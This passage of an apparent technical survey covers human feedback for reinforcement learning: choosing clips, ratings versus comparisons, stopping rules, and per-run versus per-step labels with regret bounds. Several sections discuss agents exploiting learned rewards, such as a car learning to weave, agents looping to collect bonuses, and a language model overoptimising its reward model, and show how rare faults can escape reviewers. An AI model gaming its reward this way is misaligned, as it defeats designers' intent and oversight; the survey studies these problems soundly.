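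Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to cross a square by the shortest route and plotted the clips that a program chose for the judge. The clips with the most disagreement were mostly from places the agent no longer visited. Judging such clips makes the reward model better on average but barely helps the agent.

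To fix this, they chose at random from recent runs only, usually the last ten. They combined this with more training on recent experience and with cutting each judged clip into several shorter ones. With a simulated judge, the combination beat two standard methods on all six walking and running tasks. Performance declined when they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history instead.

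Recent runs are useful only while they differ from one another. These agents were still exploring, so their runs differed. An agent that has settled on one trick repeats it in every run, which is why PBRR uses a reference policy.

A program could also pick out unusual runs for people to watch, using a measure of novelty that Lee and colleagues used for a related purpose. Before anyone answered a question, their agent explored for 10,000 steps and earned a reward that grew with the distance from its current state to the nearest states it had already visited. People then had varied clips to compare from the start, and the four-legged robot learned faster and ended up performing better. This measure would probably miss weaving, though, because every position and speed in a weaving drive is ordinary and only the sequence is unusual.

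### A fault in one run out of a hundred

Suppose an agent shows a fault in a proportion $p$ of its runs. A random sample of $n$ runs contains the fault at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, ten independent runs have a 9.6% chance of including at least one with the fault. ITERS shows as many as 500 runs in its longer experiments, and 500 independent runs would raise that chance to 99.3%.

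The second figure holds only if the fault is present from the first round to the last. If it develops in the last five rounds, only 50 of the runs could contain it, and the probability falls to 39%. Showing people clips lowers the probability further, because a five-step clip covers only an eighth of a forty-step drive. A fault that lasts one step and occurs in 1% of drives would appear in roughly one clip out of 800.

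ITERS, however, shows the highest-scoring runs, which can raise or lower the chance that a viewer is shown a faulty one. Suppose the program records 100 runs in each round and shows ten, and the fault again occurs in 1% of runs. The table gives the chance that those ten include at least one faulty run.

| Effect of the fault on a run's return | Ten best runs | Ten random runs | Five best and five worst |
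|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it above all clean runs | 63% | 9.6% | 63% |
| None | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Lowers it below all clean runs | Practically 0% | 9.6% | 63% |

Showing people the best runs is therefore an efficient way to catch faults that raise the agent's reward, such as the car's weaving. But it hides faults that lower the reward, and more rounds don't reveal them.

Training by itself removes many faults that lower the reward, but it keeps those that come with a habit that raises it by more. Under the invented driving reward, a careful car loses two steps behind lorries and earns 38 points. A reckless car earns 40 points on 99% of its drives. On the other 1%, it crashes halfway with 20 points and loses them all to a 20-point penalty. Its average is 39.6, so training favours recklessness. If the designer thinks a crash deserves a 1,000-point penalty, the reckless car's average should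 be only 29.8. A viewer shown only the best ten of its hundred drives would see no crashes.

Showing people a mixture of runs is safer. Kharyal and colleagues take some clips from recent runs with high predicted returns and the rest from runs with lower ones. In two of the three tasks where they tested this, their method did about as well without the mixture. But they measured performance by average return, which barely changes if one run in a hundred has a fault.

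### A mark, a rating or a comparison

When a viewer marks a faulty stretch of a run, ITERS adds that stretch and variants of it to its training data. The mark shows where the fault is, but a run the viewer watches and leaves unmarked adds no data. If the viewer rated every run good or bad instead, each run would contribute a label.

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on such ratings. A person watches one short clip and puts it in one of $n$ categories, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". The program predicts the clip's return and rescales it to a number $\tilde G$ between 0 (the lowest in the data) and 1 (the highest). Boundaries $B_0=0$ to $B_n=1$ divide this scale into the categories, which the formula numbers from 0 to $n-1$. The model gives the probability that the person chooses category $i$ as

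$$Q(i)=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde G-B_i)(\tilde G-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(\tilde G-B_j)(\tilde G-B_{j+1})}} .$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when $\tilde G$ lies between a category's two boundaries, so that category gets the highest probability. A larger $k$ means the person makes fewer mistakes. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\sum\log Q(c)$, where $c$ is the category the person chose for each clip. The program sets the boundaries according to how often the person uses each category. If someone calls 30 of 100 clips bad, the program puts the first boundary between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted returns.

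With only two categories and a boundary at $B$, the formula simplifies to

$$Q(\text{good})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tilde G-B)}} .$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed boundary in place of the second run, so rating a run means comparing it with an imaginary one that is only just good enough. Viewers have to keep that imaginary run in mind, and the way people graded the virtual dog suggests that they change it as the agent improves.

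White and colleagues tested the method on 20 volunteers, each of whom supervised one simulated robot for 30 minutes with ratings and 30 minutes with comparisons, in random order. On the two tasks with a measurable score, ratings did at least as well as comparisons. The advantage was clearer among the best three of the seven volunteers on each task, but this is weak evidence because those three were picked after the fact. The volunteers found rating less demanding but, on average, liked the two methods equally.

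They rated clips in only two categories, which may have limited the method. In a separate test, one of the researchers tried two to eight categories on one robot, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. With too many categories, a person can no longer say what each one means.

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Training on comparisons also worked much better on the robot tasks, even when a program supplied perfectly accurate scores. They thought this was because the rewards varied widely in size. Rating runs in a few broad categories largely avoids that problem.

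Later work has mostly changed what the program does with the ratings. Wu and colleagues treat a rating as a number as well as a category and let training decide how much weight each reading gets. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also pushes the agent away from the behaviour in low-rated runs, hardest for the lowest category. Kharyal and colleagues drop the boundaries. Their method, R4, takes one run from each category, ranks these runs by predicted return and penalises the difference between rank and category:

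$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl(\hat R(\tau_i)-c(\tau_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

If three runs have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The program uses a smooth approximation of the ranks because true ranks change in jumps and provide no useful gradient for training.

They object that the 2024 formula pulls all runs in a category towards the same return, at the category's centre. This is true only of the middle categories. When the products are multiplied out, the $\tilde G^2$ terms cancel, and the probability of the top category keeps rising with the return. The pull can't have affected the volunteers who used two categories, because neither was a middle one.

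Eight people then gave R4 up to 100 ratings on each of two robot tasks, using 4 to 12 categories. Agents learned faster and scored higher with R4 than with the 2024 formula. No one in this study made comparisons, so the direct human evidence favoring ratings over comparisons still comes from the 20 volunteers.

The wording of the question matters too. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and gave them a guide for each task. For a four-legged robot, the guide put standing upright first. The agent trained on the contractors' answers did better than agents trained on a simulated judge's answers, although only one run used the contractors.

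### Updating the agent

The reward changes after each round, but the agent keeps the behavior it learned from the old reward, and any stored experience is still labeled with the old rewards. Christiano and colleagues avoided outdated labels by using algorithms that learn only from new experience, but these need far more experience than algorithms that reuse what is stored.

Lee and colleagues kept the stored experience and recalculated every reward in it whenever the reward model changed. This *relabelling* considerably improved performance on the four-legged robot with 1,400 comparisons. It takes some computing time but no human time. Relabelling the ITERS penalty would require storing steps in their original order, because the penalty depends on the last several steps.

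Relabelling corrects the stored rewards but doesn't remove the habits the agent has already learned. Restarting the agent removes them but takes many more training steps. Fifty rounds of 10,000 steps take 500,000 steps if the agent continues from round to round. If it restarts every round and trains for as many steps as it would have accumulated by continuing, the total is 12.75 million.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways to start each training round and to use judgements from earlier rounds. They trained a small language model over four rounds, with a much larger model as the judge. Restarting from the original model each round was robust but limited how far the model could improve. Models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had learned to exploit the reward model early. Pooling the judgements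 from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. An agent that drives or walks may behave differently from a language model, but the risk of a lasting bad habit is presumably similar.

A reasonable compromise is to keep training the same agent through the rounds, then train a fresh one on the final reward. People then need to watch the fresh agent too, since it may find faults in the reward that the old one never did.

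### When to stop

ITERS ends when the user is satisfied, but a user who has seen ten clean runs may be satisfied too soon. Even if the runs are a random sample, an agent with a fault in 26% of its runs would produce ten clean ones 5% of the time. To rule out a fault rate of 1% or higher with the same confidence, someone would have to watch 299 runs and see no faults.

Stopping at the first clean batch is riskier still. An agent with a fault in 10% of its runs has a 35% chance of producing a clean batch of ten. If it doesn't improve, it has an 88% chance of producing at least one such batch in five rounds. The final check should therefore use a new random sample from an agent that has stopped learning.

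Training has to stop at that point too, or the agent will move on to behaviour that nobody has checked. Hu and colleagues saw some agents stop improving once the questions ended, and PBRR's glucose controller eventually got worse with further training. Wolf and colleagues found that the gains from further rounds shrank after the third for most methods, and that the model was still exploiting the reward slightly after the fourth.

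### What to count as effort

Most papers measure human effort by counting judgements, which can mislead because some judgements take longer than others. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole runs, but needed less than ten times as much human time because their clips were short. Kharyal and colleagues gave every method the same number of judgements and pointed out that a person has to watch two clips to make a comparison but only one to give a rating.

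Counting clips would be unfair in the other direction. Volunteers in the study by White and colleagues gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Comparing two clips took only 62% longer than rating one, so people who compared got through more clips per minute.

Minutes of human attention are a better unit, provided they include the time people spend explaining marks and watching runs they don't judge. At ten seconds a run, watching 500 runs in the ITERS grid world would take 83 minutes and produce three marks. The volunteers produced about 420 ratings in 30 minutes.

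## How much does one judgement of a whole run reveal about its steps?

When a person rates a forty-step drive, the program receives one judgement, but the agent learns from a reward at every step. A viewer who marks the faulty stretch, as in ITERS, narrows down where the fault is. Without a mark, the program has to identify the faulty steps by comparing many runs that contain the same kinds of steps in different proportions.

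### Working backwards from scores

The inference is easiest to follow if each judgement is an exact score, equal to the sum of the run's step rewards. Suppose an agent's steps come in three types, A, B and C, and three runs have these counts and scores:

| | Steps of type A | Steps of type B | Steps of type C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

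With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the unknown rewards, the runs give three equations:

$$2a+b=0,\qquad a+2b=3,\qquad b+c=2.$$

Run 1 implies that $b=-2a$. Putting this into the equation for run 2 gives $-3a=3$, so $a=-1$ and $b=2$. Run 3 then gives $c=0$. The scores for three whole runs were enough to find every reward without anyone judging individual steps.

Now suppose that A and B always occur together. The runs have counts of (1,1,0), (2,2,1) and (3,3,1), with scores of 1, 2 and 3. These scores determine only that $c=0$ and $a+b=1$. Rewards of $a=-1$ and $b=2$ fit, but so do 0.5 and 0.5, or 100 and −99. More runs in which A and B occur together would not narrow the possibilities.

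This does no harm while the agent keeps A and B together, but training favours behaviour that separates them. If the program settles on 100 for A and −99 for B, the next agent will do as much of A as it can without B. Suppose a car speeds up every time it changes lane, and viewers give its drives low scores. The scores don't show which habit the viewers dislike. The program may penalise only the speeding up, and the car then learns to weave at a constant speed. Low scores for the new drives would show that viewers dislike the weaving, but only if people are still giving feedback by then.

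The program also needs a record of the steps in each run. If it sees each run's score but not the states and actions, the reward it misses out on grows exponentially with the length of a run in the worst case. This result is from Zhuo and co-authors, cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*.

Comparing two runs reveals less than scoring each one, because a comparison depends only on the difference between their returns. Adding 1 point to the reward of every step raises the return of every forty-step drive by 40, so comparisons between such drives stay the same. Scores would reveal the extra point, and that point matters in tasks where a run can end early.

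### Least squares and its guarantee

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies an agent that learns only from scores of whole trajectories. The paper raises two concerns about asking people to score every step instead. It takes effort, and people might become more negative as the questions go on.

Real scores contain noise, so the equations rarely have an exact solution. Efroni and colleagues use least squares, which finds the rewards whose totals come closest to the scores. Let $d_i$ list how often each combination of state and action occurs in run $i$, and let $G_i$ be the run's score. After $k$ runs, the estimate is

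$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(d_i^{\top}r-G_i\bigr)^2+\eta\,\lVert r\rVert^2 .$$

The last term, with a small positive $\eta$, favours small rewards and picks one answer when several fit equally well. If A and B always occur together, it gives each about 0.5. That would encourage the agent to do A, even if A's true reward is −1.

The agent therefore also has to choose runs that make the estimate better. Theorists measure how well an algorithm balances learning and earning by its *regret*, the return it loses over $K$ runs compared with following the best policy from the start:

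$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\bigr].$$

One version of the algorithm adds a bonus for policies whose return is still uncertain. If the effect of each action on the state is known in advance, this version's regret over $K$ runs is at most of the order of $|S||A|H\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run. Halving the bound on average regret per run therefore takes four times as many runs.

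Finding the policy with the best combination of reward and bonus is computationally hard in general. A second version adds random noise to the estimated rewards and follows the policy that is best under the noisy values, which also makes the agent try uncertain steps. This version is practical to compute and can learn the effects of actions as it runs, but its bound rises to $|S|^2|A|^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$.

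When the learner receives a reward at every step, the best achievable regret is on the order of $H\sqrt{|S||A|K}$. For a small grid with 100 states, two actions and 100 steps per run, the bound for learning from scores is about 20,000 times larger. Much of that gap may come from the algorithm or the proof rather than the feedback. Liu and colleagues credit Zhang and co-authors (2025) with a nearly optimal guarantee for the same problem.

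An agent can also learn from scores without inferring any step rewards, by making every action in a run more likely after a high score and less likely after a low one. Efroni and colleagues point out that this fails when good behaviour is hard to find, because the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with run length.

### Spreading a score over a long run

A car with continuous positions and speeds almost never repeats a step exactly, so a neural network has to generalise from one step to similar ones. The simplest approach is to give the agent the whole score at the last step and zero before that. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes learning slow. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that the number of updates a standard method needs to learn action values may grow exponentially with the delay before the reward.

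One method trains a network to predict a run's final score from the steps so far. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose an agent must collect a key and then reach a treasure, and a successful run scores 10. The network might predict 3 after the opening step, 8 once the agent has the key and 10 when it reaches the treasure. Those three steps receive 3, 5 and 2 points, and all the others receive none.

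Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same if the shares in every run add up to that run's score. This guarantee suits reward correction well, because the scores determine which behaviour is best and the redistribution affects only how fast the agent finds it. But the shares are informative only if the network identifies the steps that made the difference. If a later state contains everything that affects the score, the network can use that state alone and give the earlier actions no credit. Its designers had to work around this problem.

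On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than several standard methods. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in games where rewards come late. In all these tests, the program received every score automatically.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, returned to least squares, which assumes that a score is roughly a sum of step rewards. Fitting a network this way normally means processing every step of a run to use one score. They instead draw a random subset $I$ of $n$ steps, scale up its total to the length of the run and minimise

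$$\Bigl(G(\tau)-\frac{H}{n}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)^2 .$$

On average, this equals the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on the variance of the rewards within a run. The penalty is $H^2$ times that variance, multiplied by

$$\frac1n\Bigl(1-\frac{n-1}{H-1}\Bigr).$$

The multiplier is 1 when the subset contains a single step and 0 when it contains the whole run. The main experiments use 64 steps out of 1,000, which gives a multiplier of about 0.015.

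Applied to one step at a time, the method amounts to giving every step an equal share of its run's score and averaging the shares of similar steps. In the example with A, B and C, each step's share is 0 in run 1 and 1 in runs 2 and 3, so the averages are about 0.33 for A, 0.75 for B and 1 for C. C gets the highest average, although its true reward is 0, because it happened to occur only in a good run.

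A little of this smoothing can still be useful. Ren and colleagues note that because there are far fewer scores than steps, many reward functions fit the scores, and some give the agent hardly any guidance. The penalty favours smoother reward functions.

They tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, with up to 1,000 steps per run and a score only at the end. It generally outperformed RUDDER and the method of equal shares, and removing the variance penalty made it worse on most tasks. A preference for smooth rewards makes sense for walking, where each step adds a little distance, but less sense for a crash, where a few steps deserve most of the blame.

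### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Least squares can't represent the complaint about "more than two lane changes in five steps" if the state has no record of earlier lanes. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, therefore give the reward model a memory:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

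Here $h$ is the memory and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it after each step. The score is still a sum, but each reward can depend on what happened earlier. The memory could represent the viewer's mood or something the state leaves out, such as recent lane changes.

The approach comes from *multiple-instance learning*, a branch of machine learning in which each label belongs to a group of items and the program has to infer a value for each item. Here the groups are runs and the items are steps. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts a reward for each step and is trained to make these rewards add up to the run's score.

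In one test, an agent earned a reward for each step in a treasure zone only if it had already collected a key, but the state contained only the agent's position. A network without memory had a mean squared error of 7.764 when predicting a run's score, compared with 0.391 for the best version overall.

Another version predicted the scores of these runs slightly better, with an error of 0.360, but its error on individual steps was about ten times the best version's (0.010 against 0.001). A reward model can evidently predict scores accurately and still assign reward to the wrong steps. This version learned to predict only the final score, and Early and colleagues calculated the step rewards afterwards from the changes in its predictions. RUDDER also uses changes in predictions, but it trains its network to predict the score at every step.

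During training, the agent receives the model's memory along with the current state, which also solves the memory problem in ITERS. Agents without the hidden information did poorly, even with the true reward. Agents trained with the best learned model came close to those that had both the true reward and the true hidden information, and did better than them on two of the five tasks.

The model was also fairly robust to errors. On nearly every measure, it did better than the network without memory did with correct scores, until the scores of at least 30% of the runs were swapped. But a program supplied all the scores, and the researchers limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two would be enough. Nobody knows in advance how much memory a real viewer's preferences would require.

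### Good or bad

People can't usually say that a drive was worth 37.5 points, but they can say whether it was good. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied an agent that receives one such label at the end of each run. Their example is a robot that folds clothes, where anyone can check the finished pile but nobody knows how to reward each movement. They assume that the label is a random draw with

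$$P(\text{good}\mid\tau)=\mu\bigl(w^{\top}\phi(\tau)\bigr),\qquad \mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ lists known features of the run, $w$ holds their unknown weights and $\mu$ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The features can describe the run as a whole, such as the number of times the car weaved, so the label need not come from a sum of step rewards. Chatterji and colleagues prove that regret can still grow only with the square root of the number of runs, though their main algorithm may be impractical to compute.

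Their agent tries to get as many good labels as possible, which is different from seeking the highest average return. Suppose a run's score is −3 at the halfway point, and the agent can either play safe and gain nothing or take a gamble that adds 4 points or loses 5 with equal probability. The gamble lowers the average return by half a point but raises the probability of a good label from about 5% to 37%. If the halfway score is +3, the same gamble lowers that probability from 95% to 56%.

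The best policy must therefore depend on how the run has gone so far. Taking risks after a bad start may be right for folding clothes, where a half-folded shirt is no better than an unfolded one, but a designer would probably not want a self-driving car to do the same.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, instead use the labels to infer the step rewards and then look for the policy with the highest average return. That policy needs only the current state and the time to choose each action.

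### Judging a run in pieces

Du and colleagues also ask how much an agent gains if people judge parts of a run separately. They divide a run of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and collect one judgement for each, so $m = 1$ means judging the whole run and $m = H$ means judging every step. Each step's reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$.

If the judgements are numerical scores, more segments hardly help. One algorithm has regret of at most about $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$, ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with the number of runs. No algorithm can get regret below the order of $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$ on the hardest tasks. Neither expression includes the number of segments. In a small simulation with 100-step runs, regret stayed almost the same for small numbers of segments and fell slightly for large ones.

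Suppose each step's reward contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The score of a whole run of $H$ steps then has variance $H\sigma^2$. If the run is split into $m$ equal segments, each segment's score has variance $H\sigma^2/m$, but adding these scores to get the run's score gives $H\sigma^2$ again. Regret depends on the return of whole runs, so scoring the segments separately doesn't make the estimate of that return any more accurate.

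Segments can still help when A and B always occur together, because if a boundary falls between them, two separate scores reveal both rewards at once. With whole-run scores, the agent has to try runs with more of one than the other. The algorithm starts with a phase of such exploration, and its guarantee assumes that some mix of policies produces runs varied enough to tell all the steps apart. A designer might not want a car to weave in many different ways to find out what viewers dislike.

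Splitting a run into clips could make the estimate of its return worse. If a person's error is about the same size for a short clip as for a whole drive, the sum of ten clip scores has ten times the variance of one overall score.

### Why yes-or-no labels are different

With good-or-bad labels, the number of segments matters enormously. Du and colleagues assume that each label is a random draw whose probability of being good is $\mu(x)$, where $x$ is the sum of the rewards in the segment. The upper bound on their algorithm's regret contains the factor

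$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

For a 20-step run with $r_{\max}=1$, this factor is about 22,000 if people label the whole run. It falls to 12 if they label each of four segments, and to 1.6 if they label every step. Other parts of the bound also depend on $m$, but they change much more slowly.

This happens because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. The table shows how often an agent that earns 1 point per step would receive a bad label, compared with one that earns 0.9.

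| | Whole run | Four segments | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum behind each label, better agent | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum behind each label, worse agent | 18 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a bad label, better agent | 1 in 485 million | 0.7% | 27% |
| Chance of a bad label, worse agent | 1 in 66 million | 1.1% | 29% |

If people label whole runs, both agents get good labels practically every time, so people can't tell from the labels which agent is better. With shorter segments, bad labels become common enough to reveal a difference.

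The slope of the sigmoid at $x$ is $1/(e^x+e^{-x}+2)$, or roughly $e^{-x}$ when $x$ is large. The number of labels needed to detect a small difference is inversely proportional to the slope, so it grows roughly as $e^x$. Regret grows with the square root of that number, so it contains a factor of about $e^{x/2}$. The largest possible $x$ for one segment is $Hr_{\max}/m$, which gives the factor $e^{Hr_{\max}/(2m)}$ in the bound.

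No algorithm can avoid this cost in the worst case. Du and colleagues prove that for any $c_0$ between 0 and ½, and for a large enough number of runs, there are tasks on which regret is at least of the order of

$$\exp\!\left(\Bigl(\tfrac12-c_0\Bigr)\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{|S||A|\,m\,K}.$$

The exponent can come arbitrarily close to the upper bound's exponent. The paper's simulation showed the same pattern, with regret falling rapidly as the number of segments rose from 1 to 100.

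Liu and colleagues extended both results to tasks with too many states to list, in which rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on $d$ known features. With numerical scores, the best possible regret is on the order of $d\sqrt{HK}$, which again does not depend on $m$. With good-or-bad labels, the lower bound becomes $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)\,d\sqrt{Km}$, which closes the small gap in the exponent.

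The program could also choose segments of different lengths after seeing the run, but the best guarantee came from equal lengths. A single long segment weakens the guarantee considerably because the difficulty grows exponentially with segment length. This comes from an upper bound, so a clever choice of segments could still help.

The exponential factor is a worst case that occurs when most steps in a segment have large rewards of the same sign. If positive and negative rewards roughly cancel out, or most steps have zero reward, the sum of rewards stays near zero and even a label for a whole run is informative.

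The calculation also assumes that the border between good and bad stays at a sum of zero. A viewer who has seen many good drives may raise their standards and call a run that scores 18 bad and one that scores 20 good. This shift would break the model's assumptions, but it would make the labels informative again. Comparisons can also distinguish these runs, and they don't depend on a viewer's private standard. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a viewer shown both runs would prefer the one with 20 points 88% of the time, because only the difference of 2 matters. Comparisons reach the flat ends, where labels reveal little, only when one run is far better than the other.

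### Paying for each label

Regret counts the reward an agent loses, but not the work of the people who label its runs. Dividing a run into 20 segments requires 20 labels instead of one. The lower bound from Liu and colleagues can give a rough idea of the trade-off. The average loss per run in that bound is proportional to $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}\sqrt{m/K}$. If people can give $N$ labels in total, they can judge only $K=N/m$ runs, and the loss becomes proportional to

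$$\frac{m\,e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}}{\sqrt N}.$$

This table applies the formula to the 20-step run with $r_{\max}=1$.

| Segments per run | Steps per segment | Exponential factor | Relative loss for the same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 10 | 148 | 297 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 49 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.4 | 37 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 33 |

The loss is smallest with ten segments, but four or five give most of the benefit. Labelling every step is slightly worse than labelling pairs of steps. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because they come from a worst-case bound and depend on every label taking the same effort. If a viewer has to watch the whole run anyway, pressing a button more often may take little extra effort. If people find single steps hard to judge, their labels will contain more mistakes than the theory allows for.

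The theory also limits the feedback people can give. A good-or-bad label carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. A forty-step drive contains 36 five-step stretches, so a viewer who points to one of them can convey up to $\log_2 36$, or about 5.2 bits. A program that could ask only yes-or-no questions about parts of the drive might need six answers to find the same stretch.

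## Do whole-run judgements or per-step labels train better agents?

If people label the steps themselves, the program doesn't need to do that search. Someone who labels the third of several quick lane changes as bad has already located the fault, and a forty-step drive can yield forty labels instead of one. Step labels also catch mistakes that a judgement of the whole run may hide. If a car brakes too late once but otherwise drives well, the drive may still get a good mark, which rewards the late braking along with everything else.

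But labelling steps is harder for the viewer, who often doesn't know the right action at a given moment, and it works poorly for faults like weaving, which are made up of several actions. Someone who watches the whole drive sees the sequence and what it led to. Zhang and colleagues note that people find it hard to judge single movements of a simulated body with many joints and an unfamiliar shape, but can directly evaluate the outcome of a longer stretch of movement.

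### Labelling single steps of recorded games

In *FRESH* (feedback-based reward shaping), Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) combined the two formats by having people watch runs, as in ITERS, but judge single steps. A program replays stored games to a viewer, who labels the action at a given moment as good or bad. The viewer can also label the state itself, answer "not sure", or skip the rest of the game.

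A neural network learns to predict the labels. It assumes that every state $s$ has exactly one best action, and gives each action $a$ a probability $f^{a}(s)$ of being that one. Training minimises

$$-\log f^{a}(s)\ \text{for a good label},\qquad -\log\sum_{a'\neq a}f^{a'}(s)\ \text{for a bad label}.$$

A bad label therefore makes the other actions more likely without favouring any one of them.

The network also gives an answer for screens unlike any that people have labelled. To filter out guesses, Xiao and colleagues gave it ten separate outputs, called heads, for actions and ten for states, and trained each head on a different random selection of the labels. If the heads agree closely enough, the program turns their prediction into a bonus:

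$$r=r_e+\lambda_a r_a+\lambda_s r_s .$$

Here $r_e$ is the game's own reward, $r_a$ is 1 if the agent takes the predicted best action, and $r_s$ is 1 if the next state is a predicted good one. Each bonus is otherwise 0. The weights were 0.2 for actions and 0.1 for states.

The program measures agreement by the standard deviation of the action numbers that the heads choose, but the numbering is arbitrary. Suppose six heads choose action 1 and four choose action 2. The standard deviation is 0.52, below the limit of 1, so the program accepts the prediction. If the four had chosen action 4 instead, the standard deviation would be 1.55 and the program would reject the prediction, even though the split is still six to four. This flaw may have mattered little in practice, because the program kept about 97% of the action predictions.

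Xiao and colleagues tested FRESH on two Atari games with delayed rewards. In Bowling, the points for a strike arrive only after the next turn. In Skiing, the reward for passing through gates arrives at the end of the game. People first labelled games of random play, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and gave 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing. They added more labels every 30 games during training.

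Averaged over five runs, FRESH scored 187 in Bowling and about −4,400 in Skiing. The Bowling score was 21.4% above a human expert's, while the best standard algorithm in that comparison scored 70.5. The Skiing score was level with the expert's and higher than that of a player that always took the action the feedback network rated best. The labels alone were evidently not enough in Skiing, and adding the game's own reward improved the score.

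In a further test on Bowling, action labels alone worked almost as well as both kinds together, while state labels alone didn't lead to high scores. This may be because an agent given only state labels still has to work out how to reach a good state.

The bonuses can also distract the agent early in training, when it may go in circles to collect them. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty whenever two successive states were nearly identical. This discourages standing still, but an agent looping through several different screens would avoid the penalty.

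### Live reactions to a throw

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) had already trained Bowling agents on people's live reactions. It adds a deep neural network to TAMER so that the agent can take the game's screen as input. As in TAMER, the agent doesn't use the game's score.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes and gave around 1,000 signals. Every agent at least matched its trainer's score at the game, and six of the nine did better. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes. Two standard algorithms learned nothing useful in the same amount of time.

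The trainers could react to every action, and their feedback was meant to judge single actions. But they tended to judge a throw by its result, waiting until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues therefore spread each signal evenly over the actions between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, or 76 steps at about 20 steps a second. This worked better than a spread suggested for the original TAMER, which gave those throws and spins less weight.

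Deep TAMER averaged about 180 in Bowling, close to FRESH's 187. This doesn't settle which kind of label is better, because FRESH also learned from the game's reward and people gave the labels under different conditions. Neither experiment included judgements of whole runs. The game's score was the right goal in both experiments, so they don't show whether step labels can correct a faulty reward.

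### What a good label is worth

When people label a step "good", they might mean that the agent is now in a promising position, or that this action was better than the alternatives. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that this difference affects whether a program can safely add the labels to the reward.

The first meaning corresponds to the value $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ under some policy $\mu$, and the second to the advantage $A^{\mu}(s,a)$, which compares the action with following $\mu$. COACH uses the advantage. In a constructed example, an agent stands one step from a goal worth 10 points, each step subtracts 1 point, and an agent following $\mu$ goes straight to the goal.

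| | Goes to the goal at once | Waits five steps, then goes |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 9 | 4 |
| Sum of values $Q^{\mu}$ | 9 | 49 |
| Sum of advantages $A^{\mu}$ | 0 | −5 |

If the program adds up values, it pays the agent to wait near the goal, because every step there is promising. If it adds up advantages, waiting costs 5 points, exactly as it does under the true reward. This holds in general, because the advantages that a policy $\pi$ collects in an average run add up to

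$$J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

$J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest true return. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as a reward in this way, whereas using its values as the reward can lead to a worse policy.

State labels in FRESH resemble values, which may help to explain the looping. Its action labels are closer to advantages, but with a constant added. When $\mu$ is already the best policy, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, whereas FRESH gives a bonus for the best action and nothing for the rest. If the agent can prolong a run, it can collect this bonus repeatedly.

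Labels that measure advantages would add up correctly if people judged every action against the same policy. But labels from different training iterations measure actions against different versions of the agent, so the identity does not apply when they are mixed.

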